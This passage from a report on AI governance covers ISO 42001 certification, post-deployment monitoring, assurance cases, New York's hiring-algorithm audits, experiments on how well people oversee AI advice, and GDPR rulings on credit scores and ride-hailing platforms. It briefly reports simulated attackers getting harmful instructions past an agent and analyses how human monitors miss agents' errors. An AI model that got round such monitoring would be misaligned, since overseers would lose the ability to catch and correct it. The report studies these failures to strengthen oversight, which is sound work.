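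More detailed guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, including its internal audits and procedures for correcting faults, but not individual models or decisions. The auditor normally works in two stages, first reviewing the documents and then checking whether the organisation follows them. Shorter audits usually follow each year, and the certificate expires after three years.

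The event-log control, A.6.2.8, shows why a certificate reveals little about individual decisions. It requires the organisation to decide when in a system's life to keep event logs, which must at least cover the period of use, but it does not list the events to record. A lender might satisfy the auditor with a log of only the time and score of each refusal, although nobody could use that log to discover that a refusal was based on another person's unpaid debt.

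Suppose the agent confuses 20 applicants a year with other people. If the lender finds, records and corrects the fault, it can keep its certificate and arguably deserves to, because finding and fixing mistakes is the purpose of a management system. But the lender could also keep its certificate if nobody noticed the mistakes.

Anyone relying on a certificate should read two other documents. The scope statement identifies the activities covered, which might include the software company's development team but not the lender's loan desk. In the statement of applicability, the organisation gives its reasons for including or excluding each control in the annex.

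NIST has published a crosswalk between its framework and the final draft of the ISO standard. For example, it matches GOVERN 1.5, on ongoing monitoring and periodic review, with the ISO clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. A lender can use the crosswalk to avoid writing the same document twice. But the matched requirements are not identical, so an ISO certificate does not prove that the lender has achieved the corresponding NIST outcomes.

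### Monitoring a system after release

Evidence that a control worked over a period has to come from monitoring, and monitoring methods are immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with practitioners. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has.

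Practitioners said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring tools and methods, and some did not know what to measure or what to do when they found an anomaly. They also found it hard to collect logs from systems spread across several machines or companies.

Another obstacle the report describes is that the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs often arrive late or never. A lender eventually learns whether an approved borrower repays, but not whether a refused applicant would have. It can therefore find bad loans in its ordinary data much more easily than wrongful refusals, which is another reason to recheck some refusals by hand.

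Workshop participants also asked how often to monitor, whether "continuous" monitoring must literally be continuous, and how monitoring differs from an audit. Rao and colleagues leave these questions open. Their report documents problems and sets no requirements, so a lender cannot claim to comply with it. The workshop comments come from anonymous participants and the organisers' notes, so they are useful for identifying problems but not for estimating how common each one is.

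### Continuous assurance for agents

An annual audit may miss a fault in an agent whose prompt changes every week. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes checking controls continuously, as many security teams already do. Management states a claim and breaks it down into objectives and risks. Each risk has pass-or-fail tests. Software calculates a weighted average of the results, compares it with a threshold at each level, and repeats the process on a schedule or after a specified event.

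Their worked example is a fictitious firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and an agent of its own. The firm claims that both protect data and resist attacks. The data protection tests average 0.85, above the threshold of 0.80. The tests of user interaction average only 0.77, partly because simulated attackers got harmful instructions past the agent in three out of ten attempts. Data protection has a weight of 60% and user interaction 40%, so the overall score is

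0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.818.

This is above the board's threshold of 0.80, so the overall result is "Green with Exceptions", and the firm must repair the part that failed. With these weights, the attacks could have succeeded 39% of the time without turning the result amber.

The paper acknowledges that averages can hide failures, but says that every failure remains visible as an exception. This helps a manager who reads the exceptions, but a board member supervising fifty systems may look only at the colours. A minimum that good results elsewhere cannot offset would be safer for a control as important as human review. Otherwise, a system could get a good average because its password security is excellent, even if the officer reviewing its decisions approves everything.

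The evidence for the method is thin. The example uses a fictitious firm, so it illustrates the arithmetic but does not show that the method finds faults in a working agent. Lupo and colleagues compared their method with 13 existing frameworks, and only theirs reached the level they consider necessary for continuous assurance. But they designed the scale themselves, which they list among the study's limitations. The method also accepts test results as supplied, so it would report a control as healthy even if the test were faulty.

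### An assurance case for human review

An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Engineers have long used such cases for hazardous systems, including nuclear plants and aircraft. The format suits human oversight because an organisation must explain why a training certificate or a log entry supports its claim.

Suppose the lender claims that loan refusals receive meaningful human review. It should first specify the period, say January to June 2028, and define a refusal as any application that ends without an offer, unless the applicant withdrew it. It then argues that a review is meaningful if the officer acts before the refusal takes effect, has the necessary information, competence, time and authority, and actually corrects mistakes.

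| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reviewed every refusal in time | Approval records matched against all applications without an offer | Approvals dated after the letters; files the agent closed alone |
| Officers had the information | Screen design; log of documents opened | Officers saw the score but not the bank statements |
| Officers were competent | Training records; results on files with planted errors | Officers repeatedly missed the same kind of error |
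| Officers had time | Queue lengths, staffing, time spent on each file | A typical review took 20 seconds on busy days |
| Officers had authority | Written powers; reversals that stood | Managers restored the refusals or cut the officers' bonuses |
| Reviews corrected mistakes | Independent recheck of approved refusals | The recheck found many wrong refusals |

Much of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. A long review time does not prove that an officer read a file, because he may have left it open while doing something else, although a very short one suggests that he did not read it. *Humanwashing* recommends asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether there is any evidence of that effect. Planted errors and independent rechecks measure that effect more directly than the other evidence in the table.

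Suppose the lender plants errors in 60 files and its officers catch 51, or 85%. With only 60 files, the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 92%. No law or framework discussed here specifies whether an 85% catch rate is good enough.

The kinds of error that officers miss can matter more than their average catch rate. Officers might catch all 48 files with wrong income figures but only three of the 12 containing another person's debt. The claim would then fail for applicants like the woman in the loan case, despite a respectable overall result of 51 out of 60. An honest lender would exclude mistaken identity from its claim until it had added a date-of-birth check and repeated the test.

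The main danger is that an organisation writing its own case will look for evidence that supports it. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious hazards. A lender should therefore ask someone outside the loan department to try to refute its case, and give that person access to the raw records.

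### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires bias audits but leaves companies to decide whether it applies to them. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

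The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 32% of women, the impact ratio for women is 32/40, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The required calculation does not show whether a recruiter meaningfully reviewed any rejection.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required disclosures. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases.

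These low rates show that job applicants could rarely find an audit, but not how many employers broke the law. If the students found no audit for an employer, it might not use such a tool, or it might consider its tool outside the law because recruiters do not rely on it heavily enough. It might also have published an audit that the students missed, or be breaking the law. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did.

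The good scores need similar caution. The tools may be fair by this measure, or employers with poor results may have stopped using their tools, decided that the law did not apply, or withheld the results. The 18 published audits do not show which of these explanations apply.

The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. The low number may not reflect widespread compliance, because when state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline to raise such problems, staff misdirected 75% of them.

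The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Because both teams reviewed the same companies, the comparison is strong evidence that the department's checks were inadequate. However, the auditors' cases were not proven violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a non-compliance rate for the whole city.

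The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses a covered tool. The declaration would take an employer without such a tool only a few minutes a year. Researchers would then know how many audits to expect, and could learn more when an employer publishes none. Some employers would still misclassify their tools, so the city would also need inspectors who can examine how recruiters use them.

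## What experiments show about human oversight and appeals

The AI Act's oversight rules are based on the assumption that a competent person can notice and correct errors in an AI system's output. In most of the recent experiments that tested this assumption, people missed many errors, and in some they also changed correct results into wrong ones.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The experiment closest to the loan case comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a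 timed arithmetic task and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The bankers earned what one of their chosen borrowers had repaid, so they had a reason to choose well.

One group of 460 participants decided without AI. A second group of 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third group of 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

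The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but they accepted even the strongest recommendations from either only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This was still enough to change which applicants benefited. Participants without AI slightly preferred women, while those with the fair AI showed no gender preference and those with the generic AI preferred men. The generic AI also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage.

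The team's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), shows that participants without AI had only a small preference for women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The report is less consistent about how the generic AI affected gender discrimination. One section says that both systems reduced discrimination against men, and describes a bias against women only among male participants who used the generic AI. The nationality result is the same in both publications.

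Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. For a regulator, the more worrying result is that the overseers generally resisted the advice, but their decisions still reflected some of its discrimination.

Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it, and participants overall rated the fair and generic systems as equally fair. A lender therefore can't learn from its officers' own accounts whether its oversight works. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

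HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people followed biased advice more closely than the European professionals did. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with suggestions from a simulated AI, and their choices largely mirrored its racial bias. They may have deferred more because the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, which left participants little else to base their choices on, while the European professionals had several relevant differences to weigh.

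### Errors by language models and agents

People who oversee an AI agent often review finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each and a coding agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

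Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on the others, although part of the difference is the time it takes to repair code. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

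Doctors had similar trouble with wrong advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

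Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The wrong advice may therefore have affected those who read it more than the average effect across all participants. But no group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three X-ray experiments run by a team of agents under a person's supervision. The person caught 12% of the specialised agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. In one case, the person noticed that the measurement grid was coarser than the settings specified, and an agent then corrected the program. The lead agent caught between 41% and 48% of all errors, including many of its own. A low human catch rate is less worrying when other checks catch the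 errors people miss, but three experiments are too few to establish how often that happens.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people must supervise while the agent works. The hidden defects in the coding experiment support the first claim. The second is harder to apply to a loan agent that makes 100 tool calls a minute, unless software selects the moments that need a person's attention.

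#### The 2023 mammography experiment

The best-known experiment on automation bias with AI is older and produced much larger effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

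| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The AI was simulated, and few lenders would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. The doctors in Pakistan received recommendations from a real language model, although the researchers had planted the errors. Their scores fell much less, but the two experiments used different tasks and scoring, so this does not show that doctors have become better at resisting wrong advice.

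### Why a regulator needs two rates

These catch rates don't count the correct decisions that an overseer wrongly reverses. Suppose the loan agent refuses 1,000 applications and 50 of the refusals are wrong. The officer corrects 20 of them, a catch rate of 40%, but also wrongly reverses 3% of the 950 correct refusals, or about 28. That leaves 30 of the original errors and adds about 28 new ones, so errors rise from 50 to about 58.

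The officer has overridden about 48 refusals, or roughly 5%. Since 5% of the refusals were wrong, a regulator who saw only his override rate might think he was doing the job perfectly. A regulator who saw only the catch rate would credit him with correcting 20 mistakes. A regulator needs both the catch rate and the rate of wrongful reversals to see that he increased the total number of errors.

In general, oversight reduces the number of errors only if

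catch rate × wrong decisions > wrongful reversal rate × correct decisions.

With 50 wrong decisions and a catch rate of 40%, the officer breaks even at a wrongful reversal rate of 20/950, or about 2.1%. The result also depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. The table keeps the officer's catch rate at 40% and wrongful reversal rate at 3%, and changes only the number of wrong refusals.

| Wrong refusals in 1,000 | Corrected | Correct refusals reversed | Errors after review |
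|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

The same officer who improves a poor agent's decisions therefore makes a good agent's decisions worse. A lender that improves its agent may need better reviewers, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions that a reviewer could wrongly overturn.

Some errors may be more serious than others, but an error count treats them all equally. If wrongly refusing a loan does twice as much harm as wrongly granting one, review reduces the total harm in the original example from 100 units to 88.5 and is worthwhile. A regulator therefore also has to decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, because experiments cannot determine this.

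#### Experiments that measured both

A few experiments provide both rates. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 correct answers to wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

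These doctors were revising their own answers, not supervising a machine, but the same arithmetic applies. Revising helped them because they began with many errors. At the same two rates, about 51% and 4.4%, errors among the 1,000 loan refusals would rise from 50 to about 66.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

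A larger trial was much more favourable to AI assistance. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists with AI support changed 477 of 5,264 readings from wrong to right, and about 91% of their final diagnoses were correct. However, the AI's displayed prediction was correct in about 98% of readings, so on these figures the pathologists did not improve on the AI.

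That pattern is common. *Humanwashing* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it in tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the human and improve it when the AI was not, which fits the arithmetic above.

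Trials since then have produced similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but the combination was not clearly better than AI alone. The comparison with AI alone is demanding, since AI can help doctors even if the combination does no better than AI alone, but it is the relevant one for a lender that adds an officer to an agent to reduce errors.

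### Which remedies helped

#### Explanations

Explanations can raise average accuracy without helping people reject wrong advice. In the dermatology experiment, the doctors judged whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right and the doctors had been wrong, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if a source seemed to support it and 34% if none did. When the AI was wrong and the doctors had been right, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI's answer, and in 23 of 25 if none did.

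Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. But an earlier randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, is consistent with their result. Biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

The form of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were about 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Doctors who saw either a standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses had smaller gains, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. This supports showing the officer how the agent reached a refusal, but an average gain does not show that he would notice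 a false step in a persuasive explanation.

#### Training

All the doctors in the Pakistan trial received 20 hours of training, so the trial shows that a large effect remained after training, but not that the training was useless. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* has the same problem. All 185 medical students in the study attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits. Their diagnoses improved once they could use a chatbot, but the study cannot show whether the lecture contributed.

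In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations, but most of it remained. Skill in the task may matter more than general lessons about AI. Advanced programmers and very experienced radiologists resisted errors better than beginners, although participants were not randomly assigned to skill levels.

#### An independent first judgement

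An overseer can form a judgment before seeing the AI's output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, even doctors, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. By contrast, the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that diagnoses were better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion.

Making an independent judgement first probably reduces deference but doesn't eliminate it. The dermatologists and pathologists recorded their own answers first, and some still abandoned correct ones.

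The lender would also have to mix approvals in with the refusals it sends to the officer, and hide the agent's decision on each file. An officer who receives only refusals knows the agent's answer before he opens a file, so he cannot form an independent view. Adding approvals would mean reviewing more files.

#### Known errors and feedback

Planting errors in an officer's queue measures his catch rate and may also keep him alert. The coding experiment offers indirect evidence about alertness. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Over the whole experiment, however, they did no better after a visible failure than before one. If a visible error does sharpen attention, the effect seems to fade quickly.

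Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them their results. Every participant received this feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback, from practice, or from both.

Psychologists have studied more directly how rarity affects detection in visual search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, short practice periods with many objects to find and full feedback reduced the misses. These results are a good reason to try planting errors in loan officers' work, although searching an image differs from judging a credit file. Few controlled trials appear to have planted errors in the ordinary work of people overseeing AI.

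#### Less effort to disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Software that makes it harder to reverse a refusal than to confirm one is therefore likely to reduce corrections. The extra effort may also prevent some wrongful reversals, so the lender should measure both effects before changing the software.

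More time could also help, though the evidence is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the pathology experts accept wrong advice more often, but when they accepted it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

### Experiments on appeals

Researchers studying appeals have mostly examined whether people feel fairly treated. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people loan decisions. Being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either perception.

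Being able to appeal does not always make a decision seem fairer. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested several ways to appeal a social media platform's decision to remove content. None improved people's views of the decision's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness compared with having no appeal. Many participants objected to the platform's rules or to automation itself, which an appeal against one decision cannot change.

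Neither experiment measured whether appeals corrected errors. Satisfaction with an appeal doesn't show whether it corrected an error, because a polite procedure with a sympathetic reviewer could satisfy people while upholding every wrong refusal. To measure correction, researchers would need decisions with known right answers, people who can submit evidence, and reviewers who don't know which decisions are wrong. Such experiments seem much rarer than studies of perceived fairness.

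Appeals could work better than routine review because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose 10 of the 50 wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 40 of the 950 who were correctly refused. One in five appeals would then involve a real error, compared with one in 20 of all refusals. If the officer still corrected 40% of errors and wrongly overturned 3% of correct refusals, he would fix four errors and add about one, whereas reviewing every refusal added more errors than it fixed.

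A reviewer might also catch more errors if the appeal brings new evidence. But the results on first judgements suggest that a reviewer who reads the agent's refusal before that evidence may defer to the refusal. A lender could test this cheaply by showing half of its reviewers the applicant's evidence before the refusal.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that much of the empirical research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. As a result, errors are far too common in these experiments. The advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and, for one group of doctors in Pakistan, in half of the cases. People tend to miss rare errors more often, so officers who see one wrong refusal in 20 might catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did.

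Other features of experiments could make people seem worse at oversight than they are. Researchers often choose errors that are hard to see, while some real errors are obvious. A loan officer can call the applicant or ask a colleague, which most participants could not do. An officer who misses an error may lose his job, whereas a participant who misses one usually harms nobody. But the officer may also face pressure to work faster that no experiment reproduces.

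Most experiments last a few hours at most, so they reveal little about how people review an AI system's recommendations after a year in which nearly all were correct. Records of deployed systems can show how approval habits develop, but usually not which approvals were wrong. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that human review can fail even with trained professionals, but only a rough guide to how often a particular lender should expect it to fail.

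### Should organisations have to test oversight first?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do the oversight required, and he concluded from earlier research of this kind that they often cannot. He also argued that oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. In a passage quoted in *Humanwashing*, he says such policies let agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm their algorithms cause.

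Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could not proceed without approval. If the evidence showed that overseers could not catch the important errors, the agency would have to change the design or not use the algorithm for that decision.

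The experiments since 2022 mostly strengthen his first argument. They provide less evidence on the second, because none of them tests whether a human reviewer makes an organisation more willing to adopt a bad system. The proposal would need some changes to apply to a private lender, since nobody votes on how a lender assesses loans. A regulator could review the evidence instead.

Other researchers think better design can make oversight effective. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that overseers can miss errors, add new ones and create an illusion of control. But they think an organisation has to make oversight effective by combining suitable people, technology and working conditions. An experiment that gives a person only a recommendation, with no time, tools or colleagues, tests only a poor version of such oversight.

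Their framework judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It distinguishes three increasingly demanding aims:

- handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits
- error detection, in which a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them
- synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone

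The meta-analysis shows that synergy is rare in decision tasks, but an officer who fails to achieve it could still take over safely when the credit bureau's database goes down. A lender should therefore state which aim its officer serves before claiming that he is effective.

The framework also divides oversight into several layers. One person may correct individual outputs in real time, while others look for patterns across many cases or check legal compliance. An analyst who compares thousands of refusals might notice a recurring mix-up that nobody could see from a single file. Gaudeul and colleagues made a similar recommendation after their experiment: to move from individual overseers to an integrated system that also monitors outcomes.

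The reply persuasively criticizes relying on one reviewer, and some of the remedies show that design affects what people do. But it does not establish that a particular lender's design works. Gaube and colleagues themselves say that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood, which is a reason to ask for evidence before a system affects people. Their framework and Green's proposal are compatible up to this point, but they would differ on a lender that had a carefully designed procedure and no results, because Green would make the lender wait.

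Waiting does harm if the existing human decisions are worse than the agent's, as they may well be. A lender could limit the delay by testing its officers on past applications for which independent experts have established the right answer. The draft European standard on oversight already has a section on testing for automation bias.

The test can be small. In the example with 50 wrong refusals in 1,000, an officer who catches 40% of errors must wrongly reverse fewer than about 2.1% of correct refusals to reduce the total number of errors. If he reviewed 141 correct refusals and reversed none, the lender could be about 95% confident that his rate was below that limit. At five minutes a file, this would take him less than two days. He would need more time to review a set of planted errors, which would measure his catch rate.

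## How courts and regulators have interpreted the requirements

Judges have to decide how heavily a lender may rely on a score before the law treats the score itself as the decision. So far they have done so mainly in GDPR disputes about credit scores and app-based drivers. The best-known ruling on preserving an AI system's logs comes from a copyright case in New York.

### When a credit score is already a decision

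A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. When the Hessian data protection authority declined to intervene, she sued the authority. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's highest court whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

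In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, which referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the credit bureau could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects.

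The Court did not define "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly relies strongly on the scores, but one that refuses 60 of 100 might not. The Court also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, and doubts about whether it did led the government to draft a new rule. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim of legal certainty but said the draft failed to achieve it.

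OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, which ruled on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the loan was for €5,000 and that SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. SCHUFA nevertheless gave her a score of 85.96%, which the lender, TeamBank, classed as "significantly increased to high risk". TeamBank argued that it also considered income and existing debts. The court still found that TeamBank relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply, partly because SCHUFA had built a special scoring model for TeamBank's loans. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by showing that it considered other factors.

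### How much must the applicant prove?

Other courts disagree about the evidence needed to show that a score was decisive. In March 2025, the Bamberg Regional Court inferred that the score was decisive from the commercial use of SCHUFA scores and from banks' letters, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. Munich's appeal court (OLG München) was stricter, requiring the claimant to identify a decision that rested mainly on the score (*Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

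Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took a similar view on 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a poor score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice. A lower court had held that this possibility alone entitled him to an explanation from the credit bureau. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the judgment because the lower court had never established whether anyone had made such a decision about him.

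Germany's Federal Court of Justice may have settled whether calculating a score entitles a person to a full explanation. At a hearing on 18 June 2026, its judges indicated that it does not necessarily do so, according to Ad Hoc News (2026). If they kept to that view in the ruling scheduled for 21 October, claimants in Germany will generally have to point to a particular decision to get one.

The stricter courts interpret the text better, since Article 22 concerns decisions and not every calculation that might influence one. But their approach is hard on people who don't have the evidence. Only the mail-order company knows whether it offered the man worse payment terms because of his score. A person with a refusal letter is in a stronger position, although the letter may not show how much the score mattered.

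### Drivers dismissed by Uber and tracked by Ola

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases about ride-hailing drivers. In one, four drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts. In the other two, drivers for Uber and Ola wanted to know how the platforms used their data. According to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers*, the Ola drivers asked for information including their fraud probability scores, their earning profiles and how Ola allocated journeys.

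The court had to decide which of the platforms' automated processes affected drivers significantly enough to count as decisions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* lists those that qualified: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring them for fraud, and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud. A system that assigns all of a driver's rides largely determines the driver's earnings, even though a single ride may be worth only a few euros.

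Uber said that its staff had reviewed the suspected fraud before it closed the drivers' accounts. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, at least for two of the four drivers, and treated the review as little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, and the drivers had no chance to speak to the reviewers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reads the ruling as guidance on what genuine human involvement requires.

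Two courts examined essentially the same review procedure and reached opposite conclusions. The appeal court's approach fits the purpose of Article 22 better, because a reviewer who never hears the driver's side may have no information that the software lacks. But the court did not set a minimum time for each case or require a particular qualification. It also did not require every reviewer to meet the driver in person, so another platform might pass with good written submissions and better records of its reviewers' work.

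The court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case about two of the dismissed drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

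### What counts as an explanation

An Austrian woman, CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that indicated very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, which could not explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had to tell her more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough.

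An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court thought the woman who had been scored needed the scoring formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of comparable scores from the six months before and after her own. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires.

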